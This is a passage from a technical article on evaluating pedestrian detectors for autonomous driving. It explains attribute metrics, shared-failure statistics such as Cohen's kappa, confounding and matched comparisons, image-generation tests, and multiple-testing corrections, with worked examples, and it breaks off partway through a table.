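SSD300 is far behind because it is a small, fast network that shrinks each image to 300 × 300 pixels. FCOS has by far the best log-average miss rate (LAMR) but lower recall than the two-stage detectors. Smajić attributes such differences to the number of thresholds, because LAMR averages over several while his own score uses only the one at which the detector would run in a car.

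### Measuring edges, crowds and contrast

The 21 attributes include boundary edge strength, which describes how clearly a person's outline stands out. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the image to grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
2. Apply a Sobel filter, which compares the pixels to the left and right of each pixel (dx) and those above and below it (dy).
3. Enlarge the mask of the person's pixels slightly, shrink a second copy slightly, and subtract the small mask from the large one. This leaves a thin band *B* along the outline.
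4. Average the edge values in the band and divide by 255.

As a formula, with |B| for the number of pixels in the band:

Mᵢ = √(dxᵢ² + dyᵢ²)

boundary edge strength = (1 / (255 · |B|)) · Σ Mᵢ, summed over all pixels *i* in *B*

The filter multiplies the brightness difference across a straight vertical outline by four. A coat with a grey value of 30 in front of a wall with a value of 40 therefore gives M = 40 and an edge strength of 40 / 255, or 0.16. If the wall has a value of 80, the edge strength is 0.78.

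Crowdedness adds up how much of a pedestrian's box the boxes of other people cover:

C(i) = Σ [A(i ∩ j) / A(i)] · [min(A(i), A(j)) / max(A(i), A(j))], summed over all other pedestrians *j*

A is the area of a box, or of the overlap between two boxes. The second bracket reduces the weight of boxes of very different sizes, since the people in them are probably far apart. A neighbour whose box is the same size and covers half of the person's box adds 0.5, while one whose box is four times as large and covers it completely adds 0.25.

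Smajić calculates "contrast to background" by measuring how much grey values vary within the person and within the background, then taking the difference. A person dressed in plain black in front of a plain white wall scores zero because neither region varies, so boundary edge strength is a better measure of camouflage. The study found no effect of contrast to background, but that doesn't mean detectors find camouflaged people as easily as conspicuous ones.

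Most of the other definitions are simpler. Truncation records whether the edge of the image cuts a person off, and entropy measures how varied the grey values in the box are. The simulator supplies fog intensity, time of day and ground wetness.

### Results for the synthetic images

The table shows the main effects that Smajić read off his graphs. The effects are on recall for properties of a pedestrian and on the F1 score for properties of the whole image. He gives them in per cent but does not say whether he means percentage points, which seems more likely.

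| Attribute | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Small at low levels, first marked drop above 40% hidden, collapse above 90% |
| Boundary edge strength | About 50 points lower for values below 0.1 |
| Fog | Steady decline, more than 50 points at high intensities |
| Crowdedness | More than 30 points lower at a value of 0.4 |
| Brightness of the pedestrian | More than 30 points lower for very bright people (0.9) |
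| Truncation | About 10 or 20 points lower, depending on the detector |
| Low sun | About 10 points lower than by day |
| Wet ground | Almost 10 points lower than on dry ground |

The collapse above 90% occlusion is partly a result of training. Five of the six detectors did best when Smajić trained them without people who were more than 95% hidden, had fewer than 50 visible pixels or stood more than 75 metres away. Those detectors never learned to find the most hidden people. The drop that starts at 40% occlusion is more informative, because the training images included pedestrians hidden to that degree.

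Crowdedness and occlusion are hard to tell apart, because a neighbour whose box covers 40% of a person's box often hides part of that person's body. The scoring also left out people standing mostly behind others, so recall in a dense crowd could be lower than the measured recall.

In these images, detectors had more trouble with very bright pedestrians, contrary to the usual worry about dark clothing, and the brightness of the whole image had no reliable effect. The darkest time of day in the data was the end of sunset or the start of sunrise, so the results don't cover night. The results also don't distinguish a white coat from a grey one in strong sunlight, because both raise the grey values of the person's pixels.

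### Ruling out rarity in training

A detector may do badly in dense fog because fog hides people, or because its training data had too few foggy images. Adding more foggy images should help in the second case but may do little in the first. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore call an attribute a "performance limiting factor" only if it affects detection regardless of how common its values were in the training data.

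Plotting a detector's recall over a histogram of the training data shows whether recall drops only where training examples are scarce. At low boundary edge strength, recall drops by half even though training examples are plentiful in that range, so this counts as a systematic weakness. High image contrast does not, because detection gets worse only at values that hardly occur in the training images.

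However, a histogram of one attribute can't show whether combinations of attributes are rare. The training data may include many people with weak outlines but few of them in fog. A stronger test is to add images until all values are equally common, retrain the detector and see whether the gap remains. Bayzidi and colleagues recommend doing this before permanently dismissing the rejected attributes, but they did not do it themselves.

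The rule also excludes only one alternative explanation, that a condition was rare in training. Detectors did worst under clear skies, even though these were common in training and fully covered skies were rare, so the type of sky satisfies the rule. But Smajić suspects that the real cause is something else that tends to occur with a clear sky.

### Nine limiting factors or sixteen

From nearly the same material, Bayzidi and colleagues accept nine limiting factors and Smajić accepts sixteen. Both lists include:

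- occlusion, distance, box height and crowdedness
- the edge strength of the outline, the background and the whole image
- fog and wet ground

Smajić adds entropy, box shape, the number of visible pixels, truncation, the pedestrian's brightness, the type of sky and the time of day. The most striking disagreement is over entropy, which Smajić ranks first by severity and the paper rejects.

Bayzidi and colleagues judged the curves by eye because the correlation coefficients they calculated mainly capture straight-line relationships. Boundary edge strength, for example, has a low coefficient even though recall drops sharply at one end of its range.

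Smajić also applies the rarity rule unevenly. Few training pedestrians were truncated, but he accepts truncation because it resembles occlusion. He says the main problem with box shape is the lack of varied training examples, which under his own definition is a reason to reject it. He rejects lens flare partly because there was too little data.

As a remedy, he proposes fitting a smooth curve to each graph and measuring how far the points lie from it, with a close fit indicating a strong effect. This would not work as it stands, because an attribute with no effect produces a flat line, which a curve can fit perfectly. A simpler rule would set a minimum drop in recall and a minimum number of training examples in the range where it occurs, such as a drop of ten points in a range that holds at least 5% of the training pedestrians. Any such limits are somewhat arbitrary, but two people who applied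 them to the same data would get the same list.

### One-stage and two-stage detectors

Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that the limiting factors affect detectors similarly across tasks and architectures. The curves for the individual detectors mostly rise and fall together. Mask R-CNN, which also learns to mark pixels, and Keypoint R-CNN, which also learns to mark joints, were not noticeably more robust than Faster R-CNN, although Smajić had thought the additional tasks might help.

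Truncation is the main exception. When the edge of the image cut a person off, recall fell by about 10 points for the two-stage detectors and about 20 for the one-stage detectors. The second stage may help because it re-examines each proposed region before predicting the final box. However, the three two-stage detectors are closely related, so their results are not independent evidence. They also ran at much higher confidence thresholds than the one-stage detectors.

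The similar curves are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Smajić, all six detectors use ResNet-50 as their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. (SSD300 may be an exception, since it usually comes with VGG-16.) He started from backbones pretrained on ImageNet photographs, then trained all six detectors on the same synthetic streets. If ResNet-50 extracts poor features from a foggy image, every detector built on it has to use those features. Similar failures could therefore come from the shared backbone, the shared training images or how hard the pedestrians are to detect.

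Other studies make it less likely that the training images explain all of the similarity. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, general YOLO models without pedestrian-specific training had gaps for hidden legs in the same direction as detectors trained on CityPersons.

### Measuring shared failure

Two detectors can be weak on the same slices and still miss different people, so developers need to measure both. In this invented example, detectors A and B look at the same 1,000 pedestrians, each of whom belongs to one slice:

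| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed by A | Missed by B | Shared misses expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) | 3 |
| Fog | 200 | 30 (15%) | 40 (20%) | 6 |
| Crowded | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) | 8 |
| Mostly hidden | 100 | 40 (40%) | 30 (30%) | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 170 (17%) | 29 |

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether the detectors have the same weak slices. It ranks the slices by recall for each detector and compares the ranks:

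ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

*n* is the number of slices and *d* is the difference between a slice's two ranks. A and B agree on the two easiest slices but swap the two hardest, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With only four slices, even a perfect match could easily happen by chance, so a real comparison needs many more.

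To compare two detectors on individual people, developers can use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, with hits and misses in place of labels. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with humans, calls this error consistency. Suppose A and B both miss 60 of the 1,000 pedestrians and both find 770, so they agree on 83%. Given their overall miss rates of 12% and 17%, they would agree on 0.12 × 0.17 + 0.88 × 0.83 = 75% by chance. Kappa is (0.83 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.32.

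*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) warns that overlap mostly reflects accuracy unless it is corrected for chance. But kappa, which makes that correction, can't reach 1 if the detectors have different miss rates. Here it would be only 0.80 even if B missed everyone A missed.

The last column of the table shows how much of the overlap the slices explain. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated within each slice, the detectors would share about 29 misses. They share 60, so something other than the slices must explain the remaining 31. These pedestrians may have something in common that nobody labelled, or the detectors may have the same weakness because they share a backbone.

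Labelling errors like those Scholz found can also make detectors seem to share weaknesses, because they add the same false alarms and misses to every detector's results. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that corrected annotations reduced the rate of missing objects by 50% to 72% in four well-known datasets, including Cityscapes and KITTI.

Smajić stored every detector's result for each pedestrian, which is all this calculation requires. He and Bayzidi et al. compared the curves instead, so their published results show that the detectors have similar weak slices, but not whether they missed the same pedestrians.

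### Evidence from transformers

All six detectors in the Volkswagen study are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer detectors are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven detectors, including the transformer RT-DETR, on images from CARLA. For each pair of detectors, they calculated the share of objects that at least one handled correctly and the share that both did. They counted both misses and false alarms as errors.

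The last column below is a rough kappa calculated from these shares, assuming both detectors in a pair make about the same number of errors.

| Pair | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 8.7% | 0.72 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 16.4% | 0.42 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 17.9% | 0.41 |
| RetinaNet and RT-DETR | 8.2% | 18.7% | 0.35 |
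| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 25.1% | 0.20 |

The two YOLO models share most of their errors. RetinaNet and FCOS both use ResNet-50 here, but their errors overlap only about as much as those of YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, which have very different designs. A shared backbone alone therefore doesn't seem to make detectors fail together unusually often. RT-DETR, the transformer, still shares more errors with the other detectors than chance would produce.

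A second detector also helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. When Nagao and Machida kept every object that either detector found, adding RT-DETR to YOLOv8n raised the mean average precision from 0.52 to 0.58. Adding YOLOv11n instead lowered it slightly, to 0.51. These results cover all kinds of objects and aren't broken down by fog, crowding or occlusion, so they can't show whether a transformer such as RT-DETR would do poorly on the same slices of data as the Volkswagen detectors.

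A stricter comparison uses two different sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a detector for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, on the same scenes from nuScenes. The two detectors found 28.4% of pedestrians in common and both missed another 37.1%. The camera detector found 13.7% that the LiDAR detector missed, and the LiDAR detector found 20.8% that the camera detector missed. This gives a kappa of about 0.31. Since the detectors receive different kinds of data, part of the difficulty must lie in the scene, for example in a person's distance or in a car that hides them.

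Distance explains some of this agreement. Kappa is about 0.39 across all objects, but it rises from 0.16 for objects within 10 metres to 0.48 for those beyond 50 metres. The two sensors therefore fail more independently close to the car, which is useful because a miss is most dangerous there.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the camera detector, StreamPETR, with either an older transformer or FCOS3D, a convolutional network. With all three detectors, the share of objects that only the camera found was about two and a half times as high for pedestrians as for cars. However, this result only compares pedestrians with cars, and the data don't label individual objects by light or weather.

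### Detectors that take a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects described in a text prompt, so developers can change what it detects without retraining it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested such models by inserting generated objects at random places on the road in real street images. One of the models, Grounding DINO, had blind spots, areas of an image where it consistently missed objects. These areas varied with the scene, the prompt and the model.

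The experiment used inserted objects such as robots, so it doesn't show how often these models miss pedestrians. But it does raise a problem for attribute tests, because the same network may have different weak slices when prompted with "person" than with "pedestrian on the street". A slice table would then apply only to the prompt the developers used.

### Training again with a new random seed

Training involves chance, because a program sets some of the network's starting values at random and shuffles the images. Average scores usually change little from one run to the next. *Order Matters* (2026), which used the COCO collection of everyday photographs, trained four transformer-based detectors three times each, and the standard deviation of their average precision was at most 0.15 points.

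Vision-language models that learn a new task from a few examples can be much less stable. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), three runs of the same method scored 16.6, 17.0 and 7.0 on one set of camera images. Across all the datasets, the spread between runs averaged 28% of the mean score.

The average score can also stay stable while the score for a small group changes more. Feifel and colleagues trained each of their four designs eleven times on CityPersons. Their confidence intervals imply that the headline score typically varied between runs by 2 to 6% of its mean, while the score for nearby, clearly visible pedestrians (the foreground score) varied by 10 to 23%. For the best design, BGC-HRNet-w32, that is about 0.15 points on a headline score of 9.1 and 0.9 points on a foreground score of 3.8.

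For each run, Feifel and colleagues kept the version with the best headline score on the test images, which probably made the headline scores more alike. They started every run of a design from the same pretrained backbone, so training a new backbone for each run could produce larger differences.

The Volkswagen study reports one final version of each detector. If the loss from truncation varied between training runs by the same proportion as Feifel's foreground scores, a 20-point loss would typically change by 2 to 5 points. Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain the 10-point gap between one-stage and two-stage detectors by itself, but it could easily reorder detectors whose curves lie close together.

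To find out how much the architecture matters, developers could train each detector several times with each of two backbones and compare the misses. Agreement between runs with the same architecture and backbone is the baseline. If that kappa is 0.70, and two architectures with the same backbone agree at 0.65, the architecture has little effect on which pedestrians the detectors miss. If kappa falls to 0.40 when only the backbone changes, much of the similarity came from the backbone.

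## Separating one attribute from those that occur with it

A low score for people in dark clothes doesn't prove that dark clothes are the problem. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night, whatever they wear. In this invented test set, most people in bright clothes appear by day and most people in dark clothes appear at night:

| Clothing | Found by day | Found at night | Found overall |
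|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 855 of 900 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
| Dark | 285 of 300 (95%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 775 of 1,000 (77.5%) |

A table that slices recall by clothing alone would show a gap of 15 percentage points, even though clothing has no effect. Night is a confounder because it lowers recall and tends to occur with dark clothing. Developers who responded to the gap by collecting daytime images of people in dark coats would gain nothing, since the detector already finds those people as often as other people in daylight.

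Confounding can also hide a real weakness. If dark clothing lowers recall but the people wearing it mostly stand close to the camera, where they are easier to detect, the two effects could cancel out. The Lamarr Institute warns that a low score for one attribute may come from several interacting attributes, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

### Confounders and steps in a causal chain

Clothing doesn't affect whether it is night, so adjusting for night gives a fairer estimate of the effect of clothing. Adjusting for pixel height, however, removes part of the effect of age. Children are shorter than adults and so cover fewer pixels, and detectors miss small figures more often. Pixel height is therefore a mediator, a step in the causal chain from age to the miss.

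With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away is 90 pixels tall in the image, and a 1.2-metre child at the same distance is 60 pixels tall. An adult of the same height 30 metres away is also 60 pixels tall. If a detector finds 95% of adults at 20 metres, 85% of adults at 30 metres and 80% of children at 20 metres, its detection rate for children is 15 points lower than for adults at the same distance but only 5 points lower than for adults of the same pixel height, so the other 10 points come from the difference in pixel height.

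The 5-point gap is useful for choosing training images, but a safety engineer needs the 15-point gap. A safety comparison should therefore adjust for distance but not for pixel height.

A minimum height for test pedestrians can make a test understate how much harder children are to detect than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* used the "reasonable" subset partly to separate the effect of age from that of small boxes, but the subset's 50-pixel minimum excludes some children while keeping the adults beside them.

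### Pairing similar pedestrians

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, reduce confounding by comparing each pedestrian only with a similar one from the other group. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose two groups, such as all appearances of two CARLA figures, and the attributes on which paired pedestrians should be alike.
2. Rescale each of these attributes to run from 0 to 1.
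3. For each pedestrian in the smaller group, find the most similar one in the larger group.
4. Drop the pair if the two are too far apart, by default more than 0.2.
5. Subtract one IoU from the other in each remaining pair, and average the differences.

The measure of similarity is the ordinary straight-line distance between the attribute values:

d(x, y) = √( Σ (xₖ − yₖ)² ), summed over the attributes *k*

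The matched gap is then the average over the *m* remaining pairs:

matched gap = (1/m) · Σ [IoU(x) − IoU(y)]

The method matches pedestrians on distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of visible pixels, area of the box and position of the box's left edge. Suppose two pedestrians differ by 0.10 in distance and 0.15 in visible share, and are otherwise alike. Then d = √(0.01 + 0.0225) = 0.18, and the pair is kept. If the visible share differs by 0.20, d rises to 0.22 and the pair is excluded.

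Matching only works if similar pedestrians tend to get similar scores, so the researchers checked this first. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single attribute lowered the standard deviation by up to 13%, and adding more attributes lowered it further, with diminishing returns. The attributes therefore explain some of the variation in performance but leave much of it unexplained.

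### Two weak figures in CARLA

Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the method to 24,424 pedestrians from their earlier CARLA data, apparently in the same images they had used to train DeepLabv3+. Pedestrian figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average IoU. The table shows how far each trailed the four strongest figures, before and after matching.

| Compared with | Figure 9, all | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, all | Figure 23, matched |
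|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Matching similar pedestrians removed figure 9's deficit against figure 26 and about two thirds of its deficit against figure 8. Figure 9 seems to have scored badly mainly because it appeared in difficult situations. Figure 23's deficit against figure 26 grew from 0.203 to 0.240, which suggests that figure 23 had appeared in slightly easier situations than figure 26. Random pairs gave almost the same gaps as the full groups, so the changes came from matching similar pedestrians and not from pairing itself.

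Figure 9 was already common in the training images, so adding more images of it would probably help little. Figure 23 appeared about half as often as figure 26, and the researchers suggest that adding more images of it could help. But its rarity may not explain its low score, since figure 8 was also rare and scored well.

Among the appearances of figure 26, those that matched an appearance of figure 9 had an average IoU of 0.38, while those left without a partner averaged 0.62. Matching on attributes alone therefore picked out difficult situations. Developers can look through the matched images for the property that makes them difficult.

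### Limits of the matching

The method cannot balance unrecorded attributes, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the earlier CARLA tests suggested that the network did worse when a figure stood on grass, but the type of ground is not among the five attributes. Each figure also combines clothes, hair and build, so the result for figure 23 suggests that something about the figure causes the problem but does not identify which property.

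More seriously for safety, the analysis leaves out every pedestrian the network missed entirely (an IoU of zero). Suppose two figures both average an IoU of 0.6 when the network finds them, but it misses one 5% of the time and the other 30%. The matched gap would be zero, but including the misses would lower the averages to 0.57 and 0.42.

Matching on pixel count and box area also removes the effect of body size. Gannamaneni and colleagues don't say whether figure 9 is one of CARLA's children. If it is, part of its deficit may have disappeared because the method compared it with adults who were farther away or more hidden, even though the network would still do worse on the child than on an adult at the same distance.

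Paired pedestrians can still differ in distance and size. The data include pedestrians up to 100 metres away, so two people who are otherwise alike can differ in distance by almost 20 metres and still form a pair. Box areas go up to 100,000 pixels, so boxes of 2,000 and 10,000 pixels differ by only 0.08 on that scale, although the second person is more than twice as tall in the image. A logarithmic scale for area would separate them better. One pedestrian in the larger group can also be paired with several in the smaller one, so a few unusual people can influence the average.

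### Other ways to hold conditions constant

Matching is one of several options, and they differ in what they keep the same.

| Approach | What stays fixed | What may differ or change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stratification or regression | The recorded attributes in the analysis | Everything unrecorded |
| Re-rendering | The whole simulated scene except one setting | Properties that the setting also controls |
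| Generating whole images | The wording of the prompt | The entire scene |
| Building an image in steps | The object's colour, angle or size, one at a time | The object's outline and the background |
| Inserting a person into a real image | The surrounding street | The person's other properties, and the light around them |
| Editing an existing image | Most of the image, if the editor follows instructions | Light, texture and small details |

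Stratification means comparing the groups separately within each level of the confounder. In the clothing example, the gap disappears as soon as day and night have separate columns. A real case comes from Li and colleagues, who give the average miss rates of eight detectors for adults and children by time of day:

| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
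| Gap in points | 22.5 | 25.5 | 20.1 |

The overall gap between children and adults is smaller than the gap by day or the gap at night because a smaller share of the children appear at night, when everyone is harder to detect. The figures imply that 12% of the children but about 26% of the adults appear at night. If the children had the same mix of day and night images as the adults, the overall gap would be 0.74 × 22.5 + 0.26 × 25.5, or about 23 points, which is slightly larger than the actual gap.

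The groups quickly become too small for this approach. The night column contains only 71 children, 68 of them from a single dataset. Dividing five attributes into four levels each gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the 24,424 CARLA pedestrians were spread evenly over these, each combination would have about 24, or fewer than one for each of the 26 figures.

Regression avoids such tiny groups by fitting one formula to all the pedestrians. For a miss with probability *p*, a simple version is

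ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ · dark + b₂ · night

where "dark" is 1 for dark clothing and 0 otherwise, and "night" works the same way. In the clothing example, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 2.1, so night multiplies the odds of a miss by about eight and clothing leaves them unchanged.

The formula may be wrong, however, because it assumes that dark clothing changes the odds by the same factor by day and at night. If dark clothing matters only at night, the analyst has to add a term for dark clothing at night. A regression will also produce an answer when the test set contains hardly anyone in bright clothes at night, by extrapolating from the other groups. Matching would leave few nighttime pairs, which shows that the data can't support the comparison.

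### Changing the figure or the weather in a simulator

A simulator can render the same scene again with one setting changed, which keeps even unrecorded properties of the scene the same. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* comes close to this. For each run, the researchers filled a CARLA town with one type of pedestrian under one weather setting and collected about 1,000 images. They repeated this for ten types of pedestrian and five levels of fog, using the same random seeds to keep the drives nearly identical.

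The detector, a transformer called DETR, consistently did worse on children than on adults, but gender and skin tone made little difference. The largest difference in recall between a child and an adult figure was 9.5 points in clear air and 3.2 points at 75% fog. Detection generally gets worse as fog thickens, which leaves less room for a difference, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that fog helps children.

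The researchers also found that the difference in confidence between children and adults disappeared close to the car. This fits the idea that detectors have trouble with small figures rather than with children as such. But in at least one analysis, they used the area of the box to decide whether someone was near or far. If they did so here too, they compared children and adults of similar size in the image, which removes the effect a safety engineer wants to know about. The confidence score also covers only pedestrians the detector found.

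Changing one setting in a simulator can change other things too. CARLA had only 50 pedestrian models and no easy way to customise them, so changing skin tone meant swapping in a different figure. The researchers chose figures in similar clothes but could compare only one per skin tone. Most figures show only their face and hands, which limits how much skin tone could affect the results. Raising the cloudiness darkened the sky but brightened the surroundings, so a test of cloudiness would partly measure the effect of lighting.

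### Generating and editing images

Generative models can produce more photorealistic images than CARLA, but they give developers less control. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) generates whole images from prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Its method, PromptAttack, tests programs that name the main object in an image, not pedestrian detectors. It varies several attributes at once and chooses prompts that cover every combination of three attribute values. In one test, this took 1,230 prompts instead of 18,720.

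One classifier classified minivans correctly when only one attribute changed, but when the snowy-forest prompt combined all the changes, it labeled 300 of 1,000 minivans as snowplows. Perhaps it had learned that orange vehicles in snow are usually snowplows.

Each prompt produces new scenes, so attributes other than the requested ones may also differ. The generator may also draw an actual snowplow, which would make the classifier right. Metzen and colleagues argue against this explanation because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made the mistake on only 1% of the images for this prompt. They also collected 16 matching real photographs, and ConvNeXt-B labeled six of them as snowplows. The generated images therefore revealed a real type of error but did not reliably show how often it occurs.

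In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) gain more control by building the image in steps. They cut a car out of a photograph, recolour it, rotate it, set its size and position, and then generate a background around it. The detector FCOS classified a purple coupe as a suitcase in all 16 versions of one scene, but recognised it as a car in all 16 after they rotated it by 10 degrees.

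The steps can still affect one another. When an ordinary image generator added the background, it sometimes extended the car beyond its outline, so Boreiko and colleagues trained their own version to prevent this. To check whether an error came from faulty images, they looked for cases where other detectors succeeded on the same images. RetinaNet failed on every image in one group of yellow sports cars, while Faster R-CNN made no mistakes on them. The images therefore probably did show cars, but RetinaNet might still have reacted to a subtle artefact of the generator.

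SCROD shows one car at a time, without occlusion. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation (2024)* describes a pipeline that can also place two cars in a scene. It looks for errors that persist when the details researchers don't control vary. This guards against blaming an attribute for an error caused by a random detail of one image, but not for an error caused by details that the generator adds every time the attribute appears.

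*Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios* (Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues, 2024) keeps the real street in a Cityscapes image and inserts a new person. The method chooses a free spot on the road or pavement, then asks an image generator for a person with a given age, gender, skin colour, shirt colour and action. A stick-figure drawing sets the pose. The method then uses CLIP to check the results and removes images that don't match the request.

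People who inspected a sample found that 69% of the images matched the request before this filtering and 87.5% afterwards. The filter also unevenly discarded about 40% of the correct images. CLIP confirmed only 5% of the 195 brown shirts requested, so hardly any remained in the final set. Sometimes the requested colour ended up on the shoes or trousers. With red and green clothes, the colours around the person could look too strong for the rest of the image. A detector might respond to this mismatch, and researchers comparing shirt colours would then wrongly attribute the effect to the shirt.

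The researchers have not yet made such a comparison. They had no ground truth for the inserted people, so they judged the output of three networks by eye. The strongest handled the new pedestrians without problems, while the other two made visible errors. To test shirt colour, developers would need many image pairs with the same street, position and pose. Even then, the generator might change the person's face or build along with the shirt.

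Editing an existing image can keep more of it the same. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* darkened photographs with the simplest edit, multiplying every pixel by a number below 1. This keeps every person, pose and background in place, and the model did worse for all skin tones as the images got darker. But a darkened daytime photograph lacks the headlights, street lamps and extra camera noise of a photograph taken at night.

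*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative editor for larger changes. It starts with images that the network under test handles correctly, then instructs the editor to change one feature and leave the rest alone. One test used a pedestrian detector from an experimental NASA rover. The rover had too few suitable photographs, so a generator produced the starting images as well. The editor then changed the background, and the test checked whether the detector still found the person in the rover's path.

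Across all tests, automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the required condition, such as a pedestrian in the path, but this doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. Some edits to the natural background also changed the lighting, which turned out to be a separate cause of failure in tests of a driving network. SeFaR can uncover such side effects because it uses a vision-language model to compare each failed image with its original and list the differences.

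On average, 16.3% of the tests made the network fail. This figure overstates how fragile the networks are, because Mozumder and colleagues left out combinations of task and feature in which the first round of edits caused no failures. It also counts only changes from correct to incorrect, because the tests start with images the network got right. In the invented example of 1,000 scenes rendered with a bright and a dark coat, the detector found 910 people in bright coats and missed 90 of them when the coat was dark, a failure rate of 9.9%. But it also found 20 people in dark coats whom it had missed in bright ones, so the miss rate rose by only 7 percentage points.

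Some failures may come from the editing itself rather than the changed feature. Developers could measure this by having the editor reproduce each image without changing anything. If the detector then misses 4% of the pedestrians it found in the original images, and 10% when the editor also darkens their coats, only about 6 percentage points can be attributed to the darker coats.

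## When a gap on a rare combination is more than chance

Before developers look for the cause of a gap, they should check whether chance could have produced it. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, a detector misses 10%. The slice "children at night" contains 40 pedestrians, and the detector misses 10 of them, or 25%. Assume for now that the 40 are different children, each in a different scene.

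### Ten misses among 40 pedestrians

Another 40 children would probably give a slightly different miss rate. A 95% confidence interval shows which true miss rates fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for small slices:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed miss rate, *n* the number of pedestrians and *z* = 1.96. For 10 misses among 40 pedestrians, the interval runs from 14% to 40%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no misses, because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for no misses among 40 runs from 0 to 9%.

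A significance test starts from the opposite end. If the true miss rate for children at night were 10%, like everyone else's, the detector would miss four of the 40 on average. The chance of 10 or more misses is

P = Σ C(40, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 10 to 40

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 40. The result, called the p-value, is about 0.005, or one in 200. By the usual limit of 0.05, the gap is clearly significant.

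### Searching 162 slices

That calculation is valid only if the developers chose this slice in advance. If they found it by searching all 162 slices that nine two-valued attributes produce, any of those slices could have shown such a gap by chance. Even if every slice had 40 people and a true miss rate of 10%, about 162 × 0.005 = 0.8 slices would show 10 or more misses. If the slices were independent, the chance of at least one such slice would be 56%. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, note that even eight tests at a significance level of 0.05 have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

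The Bonferroni correction divides the significance limit by the number of tests. For 162 slices, the limit becomes 0.05 / 162, or about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the slices overlap. The gap for children at night is no longer significant, since its p-value is 16 times the new limit. To reach significance, the detector would have to miss at least 13 of the 40. If its true miss rate for them is 25%, it would miss that many only about 18% of the time, so the corrected test would usually fail to detect a real weakness of this size.

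The correction has to count every slice the developers looked at, including those they didn't report. This is difficult when an analyst filters a table by hand and follows up whatever looks odd. Listing suspected weaknesses in advance helps a lot. If a safety team had listed children at night as one of five before the test, the limit would be 0.01, and the gap on that slice would count as more than chance.

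### Accepting a limited share of false alarms

A list of suspected weaknesses can tolerate a few mistakes, because someone will check it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the flagged slices, to a chosen value α:

1. Sort the p-values of all *m* slices from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, the one after that with 3α/m, and so on.
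3. Find the last p-value that does not exceed its limit.
4. Flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

With α = 10% and 162 slices, the ninth limit is 9 × 0.1 / 162 = 0.0056. The children-at-night slice would pass if eight other slices had smaller p-values. If it had the smallest p-value, its limit would be 0.0006, and it could pass only if a slice with a larger p-value met its own limit.

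Li and colleagues' final results, for example, cover eight detectors tested on 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. The table below shows the five smallest of the eight p-values, recalculated from the reported miss rates. The last column gives the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for α = 5%.

| Detector | Missed, lighter skin | Missed, darker skin | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
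| RetinaNet | 8.3% | 4.4% | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.9% | 3.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.2% | 3.0% | 0.011 | 0.019 |
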